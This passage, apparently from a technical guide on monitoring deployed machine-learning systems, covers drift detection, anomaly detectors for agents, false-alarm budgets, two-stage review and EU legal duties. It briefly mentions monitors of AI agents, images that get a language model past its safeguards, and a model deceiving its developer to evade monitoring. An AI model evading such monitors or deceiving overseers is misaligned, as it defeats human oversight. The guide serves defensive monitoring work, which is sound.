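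A model that answers one paraphrase of a question badly will often answer the others badly, so the answers are not independent. If the correlation between answers to the same question were 0.5, the 180 answers in a set would give only as much information as about 51 independent ones. Kaplan therefore computes the margin of error by resampling whole questions with all their paraphrases.

He also compares two samples of answers from the same model, where any difference is due to chance. In 40 such comparisons, the 95% interval wrongly excluded zero twice, as expected. The smallest drift the instrument can detect 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors. That is at best about 3 percentage points, for a model that nearly always gives the good answer, but 6.5 to 11 points for less consistent models and 11 to 23 for harmful requests. Most of the noise comes from the tested model's randomness, so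 adding questions helps more than finding a better classifier.

Kaplan created drift of a known strength by training the open model Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice with different shares of subtly harmful answers. The table shows the change in the share of good answers about resources and powers, in percentage points, compared with training only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training data | Model reasons before answering | Reasoning switched off |
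|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

With reasoning on, the drift was undetectable up to a harmful share of 75%. Measurements of the model's activations changed steadily with the harmful share, and so did the answers when reasoning was off. A monitor that tests only the default setting can therefore miss a large change that appears when an operator turns reasoning off to save money.

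The study covers two small models, and Kaplan caused the drift deliberately. The stated precision may also be optimistic for monitoring over months. Readings of an unmodified model differed by up to about 3 points between server instances, which is as large as the smallest drift the instrument can detect. A monitor that compares October's readings with March's can't avoid such differences unless it can still run the old version alongside the new one.

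### Agents

An agent is a system that chooses actions over many steps, such as a robot or a language model that uses software tools. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag and colleagues point out that a classifier's inputs come from outside, while an agent's actions help determine what it observes next. One odd action can cause a long series of unusual observations, which a sequential test would wrongly count as separate pieces of evidence.

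It also means that each state can look normal while the step between states does not. A drone with a weak motor passes through ordinary heights and speeds but climbs too slowly for the power it uses. Detectors for such faults learn to predict the next state from the current state *s* and action *a*. One of those in the benchmark draws many predictions from several networks and takes the smallest squared error:

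score = min ‖s_(t+1) − ŝ_(t+1)‖²

The anomaly score is high only if none of the predictions came close. Mittag and colleagues tested eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander. They added sensor faults to recordings but introduced action faults during live runs, because the agent would have responded to them. Several detectors accurately detected corrupted observations and abrupt switches in conditions, but delayed observations and changes in the effects of actions remained difficult to detect.

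*DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler detector. For each variable in a window of recent steps, it computes the mean and a measure of how similar the latest value is to the earlier ones. Isolation forests then score these two numbers. A previous method computed 794 features per window. Aljaafari and colleagues report accuracy about five percentage points higher than strong alternatives, with about 600 times less computation. The detector scores each variable separately and ignores the actions, so it could miss the drone's weak motor if height and speed each stay within their usual patterns.

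A software agent's sequence of actions can also be anomalous even when each action is permitted. An agent that updates the site's pet listings normally reads a record, edits it and saves it. Four hundred reads in a row would be very unlikely under the usual transition probabilities. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that it was monitoring sequences of actions.

Some developers also use a verifier, a model that scores an agent's progress after every step. *E-valuator* (2025) turns these scores into a sequential test of whether the agent will finish with a correct result, and controls the chance of flagging a run that would have succeeded. A likelihood ratio shows how such a test can do without independence. Let p_1 be the density of a whole sequence of scores in successful runs and p_0 the density in failed ones. The ratio

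M_t = p_0(s_1, …, s_t) / p_1(s_1, …, s_t)

averages 1 in successful runs, however strongly the scores depend on one another. By Ville's inequality, it reaches 20 in at most 5% of them.

Suppose a verifier gives the same score ten times, and that score is 1.5 times as common in failed runs. Treating the scores as independent gives a likelihood ratio of 1.5^10, or about 58, which would trigger an alarm. But if the later scores only repeat the first, the correct ratio is still 1.5. The densities p_0 and p_1 are hard to estimate because long sequences vary in many ways and a new kind of task can change both.

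### Monitors that keep learning

In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) monitor robots controlled by vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. During each attempt at a task, their monitor uses a small network to estimate from the robot model's activations whether the attempt will fail. After every attempt, the software refits only the small network's last linear layer to the outcomes so far. It also pulls that layer toward its original weights, which matters most while there are few outcomes.

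The alarm threshold τ adapts separately, and only after successful attempts, because an alarm can be false only if the attempt succeeds:

τ ← τ + 0.05 × (1 if the alarm sounded, otherwise 0, minus 0.1)

A false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045, and a success without an alarm lowers it by 0.005. The two balance when one success in ten causes an alarm. After N successes, the share of false alarms is within 21/N of that target for any scores between 0 and 1, even if they are not independent. This bound is 21 percentage points after 100 successes and about 2 after 1,000, and it applies only to the average over the whole history.

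In simulation, the false alarm rate was 0.082 to 0.089 across the test suites. It rose to between 0.19 and 0.37 when the lighting and the objects changed together, because failures became so common that few successes remained to correct the threshold. In the suite used for design, updating the threshold after every attempt lowered the false alarm rate to 0.005 but caught only 29% of failures, compared with 94% when updating only after successes.

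Learning raised the AUROC for ranking failures above successes by 0.02 to 0.05 on four of five simulated test suites. Resetting the monitor whenever a drift test fired did worse than never updating it, apparently because a reset discards useful knowledge. Jadhav and colleagues compared attempts at each task only up to the length of the shortest one. Simulated failures always ran to the time limit, so without this precaution, elapsed time alone would have identified every failure in one suite at a false alarm rate of about 10%.

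They also replayed 434 recorded runs of real robot arms in which the task and the model's weights changed without warning. After the change, the learning monitor had an AUROC of 0.656, which is still modest but higher than 0.536 for the fixed monitor and 0.613 for a monitor reset at exactly the right moment. Before the change, the learning monitor did worse than the fixed one, at 0.56 compared with 0.62. They give no false alarm rate for the real robots because each stream had only five runs for setting the threshold. The monitor has not yet run live.

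The method needs to know whether each attempt succeeded. Failure is obvious at once when a robot drops a cup, but it may not be when an assistant gives poor advice about a sick dog. If an alarm stops the robot, nobody learns whether the attempt would have succeeded, just as a lender who rejects a loan application doesn't learn whether the applicant would have repaid.

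## Designing the monitoring system

A monitor for a live service usually combines several of the detectors described so far. Its designers have to decide where to measure, what to store, what counts as normal, how many false alarms the staff can handle, and who acts on an alarm.

### Where to measure

Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, in *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, recommend starting from what the system must achieve. The designers then list every point where data enter the system, pass between models or leave it, and ask what could go wrong at each. Only the points with a real threat, called "critical data paths", get a monitor, because every monitor uses computing time.

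If the adoption site's assistant reads the classifier's label before answering questions about a pet, a wrong label leads to a wrong answer, so the site should check the label before the assistant uses it. Some threats can be detected only by examining two inputs together. For example, Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues mention images that make a language model accept a harmful prompt its safeguards would otherwise block.

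Kaakai and Raffi list design principles from a French industrial research programme, including that the monitor and the model should not fail for the same reason. A feature distance computed from the dog-and-cat classifier breaks this rule, because a fox can cause errors in both the classifier and the distance. Computing the distance from a separate pretrained encoder is safer. The site also needs an alarm for missing data, since a monitor that receives no scores will otherwise raise no alert.

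The monitoring system also has to match up logs from different servers, which participants in workshops described by Rao and colleagues found difficult in distributed systems. If each uploaded photograph keeps the same identifier through every model, operators can trace a bad answer back to it.

### What to keep

Storage costs differ enormously between signals. The table assumes 100,000 requests a day and photographs of 3 megabytes.

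| Record | Size per request | One year of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 3 MB | 110 TB |
| Embedding of 768 numbers, two bytes each | 1.5 KB | 56 GB |
| Anomaly score | 4 bytes | 146 MB |

The site can keep every score for years, but engineers who later adopt a better score can compute it for old traffic only if they still have the photographs or embeddings. A reasonable compromise is to keep all scores, a few months of embeddings, and the photographs from flagged requests and a random 1% of the rest. The random sample is essential because flagged photographs do not show what normal traffic looks like.

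Each record should also include the versions of the model, reference set and threshold. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) adds that investigators need to know about changes in permissions, design decisions and approvals, as well as what the system did.

Removing names does not make such records anonymous. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and activity details can help identify a user, and Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues cite evidence that people may be identifiable from anonymised medical signals. The site should therefore delete location data from photographs, restrict who can open them, and set a deletion date for each kind of record. Deleting records sooner protects users better but makes slow changes harder to investigate.

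### Choosing and maintaining the reference set

The reference set should cover every condition the site accepts as normal, including evenings, weekends, old phones and kitten season. It should also be separate from the classifier's training data, because a network often produces more confident scores on examples it was trained on.

Unnoticed faults in the reference set can make the monitor miss the same faults later. Suppose the site chooses a threshold that 0.1% of reference photographs exceed, and 1% of the reference photographs come from a broken phone camera. Even if every photograph above the threshold came from that camera, only a tenth of the camera's photographs would exceed it. The monitor can therefore flag at most about 10% of future uploads with the same fault, however strange they look.

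Checking a random sample of the reference photographs helps to limit this problem. If a person examines 300 and finds no faults, the true share of faulty photographs is below about 1% with 95% confidence. In general, finding no faults in *n* independent checks gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/n. Examining the highest-scoring reference photographs also helps, because faults tend to be concentrated there. Deleting them all automatically would be a mistake, because some are valid photographs of unusual dogs.

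An outdated reference set causes needless alarms. After the site signs up shelters with dim kennels, a reference set of bright photographs triggers alarms every day, and the staff learn to ignore them. Automatically replacing the set with the last seven days of traffic stops these alarms but also hides gradual decline. If the average score rises by 0.02 standard deviations a day, each day's average is only 0.08 standard deviations above the previous week's, even though the total rise after 100 days is 2 standard deviations.

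The site should therefore keep a fixed reference set alongside a recent one. A person should approve any addition to the fixed set, and the site should keep the old version. Repeated additions need particular care because they eventually left the monitor unable to detect anomalies in the earlier safety-classifier experiment.

### Timescales and a budget for false alarms

False alarm rates add up across detectors, so the site should set one budget and divide it. The following would be a plausible start.

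| Timescale | What the site tests | False alarms allowed |
|---|---|---|
| One photograph | Feature distance, damaged files | 50 a day, sent to reviewers |
| One minute | Average energy, number of repeated images | One a month |
| One hour | 200 metrics, such as average scores by phone model and region | One a month |
| One week | Scores against the fixed reference set, errors in a labelled sample | One a year |

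Engineers would receive about two false alarms a month from the last three rows. The count of repeated images is meant to catch bursts such as the 700 identical cat photographs. Rao and colleagues list how often to monitor as an open question, and one participant asked whether "continuous" monitoring really means continuous. For the site, the right frequency depends on how quickly damage builds up.

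### Why most alarms are false when anomalies are rare

Suppose 10 of the day's 100,000 photographs are anomalous, and a detector flags 95% of anomalous photographs and 1% of normal ones.

| | Photographs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalous | 10 | 9.5 |
| Normal | 99,990 | about 1,000 |

Only 9.5 of about 1,009 alarms (0.94%) are real. If each alarm takes 30 seconds to review, reviewers must work more than eight hours a day to find nine or ten photographs. For half of the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%.

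With π for the share of anomalous inputs, the general formula is

share of alarms that are real = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Test sets usually have a much larger π than live traffic, which makes alarms look more reliable than they will be. Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, examined 510 alarms from monitors of AI agents, in four combinations of dataset and monitor. Between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms concerned safe behaviour.

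The share of alarms that are false could be far higher on live traffic than in a test set. Suppose one run in five is unsafe in the test set and half of the alarms are false. An alarm then raises the odds that a run is unsafe from 1:4 to 1:1, a factor of four. If only one live run in 1,000 is unsafe, the same factor of four means that only about 0.4% of alarms are real.

### Two-stage review

A second, slower check can examine only what the first one flags. If it keeps 90% of the real alarms and 5% of the false ones, the site's 1,009 alarms shrink to about 59, of which 8.6 are real. The share of real alarms rises from under 1% to about 15%, but the detection rate falls from 95% to 85.5%. Because the second check runs on only about 1% of the traffic, it can use 100 times as much computation per photograph as the first and still use about the same amount in total. Anthropic's token-level monitor,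 described in the previous section, works this way.

These figures assume that the second check makes different mistakes from the first. If dim lighting causes errors in both, most of the false alarms will remain. Reviewers should also see a few randomly chosen photographs that the first check passed, since otherwise nobody would discover what it misses.

When there are still too many alarms to review, the order of review matters. Yan and colleagues found that their monitors' scores left real and false alarms mixed together, so a stricter threshold would not have separated them. They trained a second model to rank the alarms, using runs known to be safe and a pool of unlabelled alarms. The monitor had accepted the known safe runs, so a model that only learns to recognise runs like these may repeat the monitor's mistakes on false alarms, which are safe runs it rejected. Their method therefore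 shifts the safe examples toward the monitor's alarm boundary and avoids treating every alarm as unsafe.

The ranking puts likely false alarms first. With a review budget of 5% of alarms, it found a third more false alarms than the best comparable method, but 5% of 510 alarms is only about 26, so the improvement is probably a few cases. Its average precision was 0.644, while a random order would score about 0.39 to 0.58, the share of alarms that were false. This is a useful but modest gain on benchmark data. A site that mainly aims to catch real problems should start reviewing from the bottom of the list.

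### Two hundred metrics at once

If each of the 200 hourly metrics has an average run length of 10,000 observations, a single metric raises a false alarm about once every 14 months. Together they raise 200/10,000 = 0.02 false alarms an hour, or one every 50 hours on average. Correlation between the metrics does not change this average, but it makes the alarms arrive in clusters. For example, one unusual evening might set off twenty metrics, and then there might be no alarms for weeks.

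To limit false alarms to one a month in total, each metric needs an average run length of about 144,000 hours, or 16 years. CUSUM can achieve this with little added delay because its delay grows only with the logarithm of the run length. For a shift of one standard deviation, its first-order delay rises from 18 hours to 24. The average delay for a threshold on single values rises far more, from about 300 hours to about 2,400.

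The software should also group alarms that occur together. If every metric for one phone model rises after an app update, the engineer needs one message about that model instead of a separate one for each metric.

### Persistence rules

A persistence rule raises an alarm only when a test fails several times in a row. Suppose an hourly metric exceeds its limit 1% of the time by chance, and an alarm requires three such hours in a row. If the hours are independent, one metric raises a false alarm about every million hours, and 200 metrics together raise one about every seven months.

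Real metrics often stay high for a while because the same users remain active. If half of all high hours are followed by another high hour, one metric raises a false alarm every 800 hours, and all 200 metrics together raise one every four hours. The designer should therefore measure how long metrics stay high by chance, instead of multiplying hourly probabilities as if the hours were independent.

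A persistence rule, which raises an alarm only after several consecutive readings over the limit, also delays detection. If a fault pushes the metric over its limit in half of all hours, a rule that requires three such hours in a row takes 14 hours on average to raise an alarm. CUSUM usually makes better use of the same evidence, because it counts a very high value for more than a slightly high one and does not reset its total after one normal hour. Persistence rules are easier to explain and work well for faults that push every reading over the limit, but they cannot detect an anomaly that appears in only one input.

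### Controlling the share of false discoveries

Another approach limits the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of alarms that are false. For a batch of *m* tests, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest *k* for which

p_(k) ≤ k × q / m

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected fraction of flagged metrics that are false alarms. It sorts the p-values of *m* metrics from smallest to largest, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th p-value is at most *kq/m*, and flags the metrics with the *k* smallest p-values. If the tests are independent, the FDR is at most *q*. With 200 metrics and *q* = 10%, the first three limits are 0.0005, 0.001 and 0.0015. The procedure would therefore flag metrics with p-values of 0.0002, 0.0007 and 0.0012, whereas the Bonferroni correction, which applies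 the 0.0005 limit to every metric, would flag only the first.

A live monitor cannot wait for future p-values before it sorts them. An online rule called LOND instead sets the limit for test *t* from the number of alarms so far, D_(t−1):

α_t = β_t × (D_(t−1) + 1)

The designer chooses the values β_t in advance so that they add up to q. Each earlier alarm makes the next limit looser, because a longer list of alarms can include more false ones without exceeding the permitted share.

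The proof of the guarantee bounds each test's expected contribution to the false share. If test *t* raises a false alarm, the final number of alarms is at least D_(t−1) + 1, so this alarm adds at most 1/(D_(t−1) + 1) to the false share. It occurs with probability α_t, so its expected contribution is at most β_t. These contributions add up to at most q over all tests.

The proof requires each p-value to be valid regardless of what happened in earlier tests, and correlated metrics violate this condition. Testing with fair bets removes the requirement. If the bettor's final wealth in test *t* averages at most 1 when nothing is wrong, raising an alarm when that wealth reaches 1/α_t keeps the false discovery rate (FDR) below q under any dependence between tests.

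FDR control has drawbacks when anomalies are rare. If nothing is wrong, every alarm is false, so the FDR equals the chance of raising any alarm. Running Benjamini-Hochberg every hour at q = 10% would therefore cause a false alarm about every ten hours if the metrics are independent. LOND can instead become too strict, because its significance thresholds must shrink as the tests continue, and checking 200 metrics every hour takes 1,000 tests in five hours.

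The site could restart LOND each week and spread q evenly over the week's 33,600 tests. The limit would start at about 0.000003 and double after the first alarm. In a normal week, the chance of any false alarm would be at most 10%. A budget based on average run length is simpler for a mostly quiet service. FDR control is more useful when there are many real anomalies every day, such as when an operator screens thousands of accounts.

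### Setting thresholds by replay

Formulas for false alarms depend on assumptions that real traffic breaks, so the final thresholds should come from replaying clean traffic:

1. Choose a period of accepted traffic that did not help to build the score or the reference set.
2. Run the complete monitor over it in the original order, including persistence rules and resets.
3. Count the alarms at different thresholds and choose one that fits the budget.
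4. Insert known faults at random times and measure how many the monitor detects and how quickly.
5. Check the chosen threshold on a later clean period.

The order matters because shuffling would destroy the daily cycle and the correlation between neighbouring inputs. The faults in step 4 could be ten minutes of garbled uploads, a gradual darkening and a few foxes. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues recommend testing monitors on artificially altered inputs, and point out that this is easier than testing the model itself. The engineer only has to check whether the monitor flags the altered inputs. A good result is still only weak evidence that the monitor would catch other kinds of fault.

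A short replay cannot confirm a low false alarm rate. By the same rule of 3/n, a month without alarms is compatible with an underlying rate of up to three false alarms a month. To confirm a rate below one a month, the site would need about three months without an alarm. Replaying whole days in different orders gives more sequences to test, but it can't add a public holiday or a kitten season that the original data lack.

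### When to reset

A CUSUM total should not simply keep growing after an alarm. If a shift of one standard deviation lasts 100 observations, the total in a detector designed for that shift, with a threshold of 7.35, reaches about 50. After the repair, the total falls by 0.5 per observation, so the alarm continues for about 85 more observations. But resetting the total to zero while the fault continues causes a new alarm about every 15 observations.

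A better rule is to open one incident at the first alarm, hold the total at the threshold, and reset the total once engineers have repaired the fault. The other detectors should keep running, because a second fault can begin during the first. If the engineers decide that the change is harmless, they should update the reference set before resetting the total, or the alarm will return. The system should require a recorded reason for every reset.

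Updating the model changes its logits, activations and embeddings, so their old reference values no longer apply. Scores from a separate encoder remain valid, and the site should keep their history. Before switching models, the site can run the new model on stored clean photographs, compute new reference scores and replay recent traffic to set new thresholds.

It should also run both models on the same live photographs for a few days. Without this comparison, a reset at the moment of the update could hide a fault that the update caused.

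Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues suggest recalibrating monitors regularly as part of maintenance. Regular checks are sensible, but automatically recalibrating on the latest traffic would make gradual drift part of the baseline, as the rolling reference set does.

### From logging to stopping

The response should become stronger as the evidence and the possible harm increase. The adoption site could use four levels.

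| Response | Typical trigger | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Log | One slightly unusual score | The software stores the record and the service continues |
| Ask for review | Both stages flag a photograph | A person checks it before the listing appears |
| Fall back | A burst of garbled or repeated images | Uploaders choose "dog" or "cat" themselves, and the engineer on duty receives an alert |
| Stop | The fallback fails, or wrong answers could cause serious harm | An authorised person switches off the feature |

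Simple cost estimates help set the boundaries. Suppose a 30-second review costs $0.25 and a missed anomalous photograph costs the site $20. Reviewing is worthwhile when the probability of an anomaly is above 0.25/20, or 1.25%. Only 0.94% of first-stage alarms are real, so reviewing them all would cost $252 a day to prevent losses of $190. After the second stage, reviewing costs about $15 a day and prevents losses of $171. In a clinic, where a missed case could lead to a death, even first-stage alarms might be worth reviewing.

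A fallback has to handle the traffic it receives. Having a person label every photograph would take 833 hours of work a day, so the site asks uploaders to choose the label. An older model is another option, provided the fault does not affect it too. The software should switch to the fallback automatically if harm would build up faster than an engineer can respond.

Kaakai and Raffi also require that the monitor not endanger the system. If a few odd uploads can switch off the service, one person could shut it down at will by uploading pictures of foxes. The site should require evidence from many users before it stops anything.

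Every alarm needs a named person, a deadline, a short list of first checks, and a statement of who may stop the system. Staff should rehearse the procedure, including at night.

### What practitioners and deployments report

Rao and colleagues held three workshops in April and May 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. Participants said they lacked trusted standards and did not know whether anyone had assessed the available monitoring tools. They also asked how to set a performance baseline and how far a system may deviate from it before someone intervenes. One participant asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" There was no plan for handling detected anomalies, and nobody had settled who was responsible.

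Other barriers were the cost of computing and human review, a shortage of qualified staff, and weak incentives to share information about incidents. The workshop findings come from notes on participants' opinions, so they don't show how common each problem is. Rao and colleagues add that useful research may go unnoticed because it describes monitoring outside AI. Many of the statistical methods in this field come from factory quality control and signal processing, so the field may lack agreed procedures more than it lacks detectors.

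Automatic monitors seem to miss many incidents in production systems. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative-AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A site therefore needs an easy way for users to report problems. A workshop participant warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when they are unhappy, so these reports can reveal a fault but are a poor estimate of how often it occurs.

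Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues cite a study in which polyp detection became much worse when the hospital or lighting changed, even though the developers had used training methods meant to prevent this. They also cite a system for diabetic eye disease that failed on unfamiliar imaging equipment. These failures are a reason for hospitals to monitor images by site and device, but they don't show how well a monitor would have worked. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues also outline a monitored system for diagnosing heart disease from heart recordings, ultrasound images and patient records, but it is a proof of concept without results from patients.

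### Legal duties in the European Union

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after they go on the market. According to Springlex's *Post-market monitoring by providers and post-market monitoring plan for high-risk AI systems* (2024), an unofficial copy of the article, providers must actively and systematically collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime. The monitoring should be proportionate to the technology and its risks. The article does not prescribe a detector or threshold.

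The start date of the monitoring duty is not entirely clear. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. It did not postpone the chapter containing Article 72, which sets out the monitoring duty. *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, a page on the online legislation tracker Digital Policy Alert, therefore lists the duty as applicable since 2 August 2026 for many Annex I products.

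That date probably has little practical effect, because the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk and the requirements that monitoring is supposed to check. Systems on the market before the new dates are also exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Most providers can therefore plan for December 2027 or August 2028, but a company with an Annex I product should get legal advice sooner. The clinic's model would probably fall under the 2028 date if it counts as a medical device that needs outside assessment. The adoption site's classifier would probably not be high-risk.

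Providers must base their monitoring on a written plan, which forms part of the system's technical documentation. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a voluntary template for the plan. The template was originally going to be binding, and making it voluntary lets providers adapt the plan to their organisation.

The AI Act has a separate reporting duty for serious incidents. Sidhu and colleagues give the deadlines as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other cases. The Act's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm, so an anomaly alarm or a near miss does not by itself have to be reported. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, also covers some events before any harm occurs, such as a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially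 increases catastrophic risk. Developers must report such incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The person who handles alarms therefore needs to know which ones could start a legal deadline.
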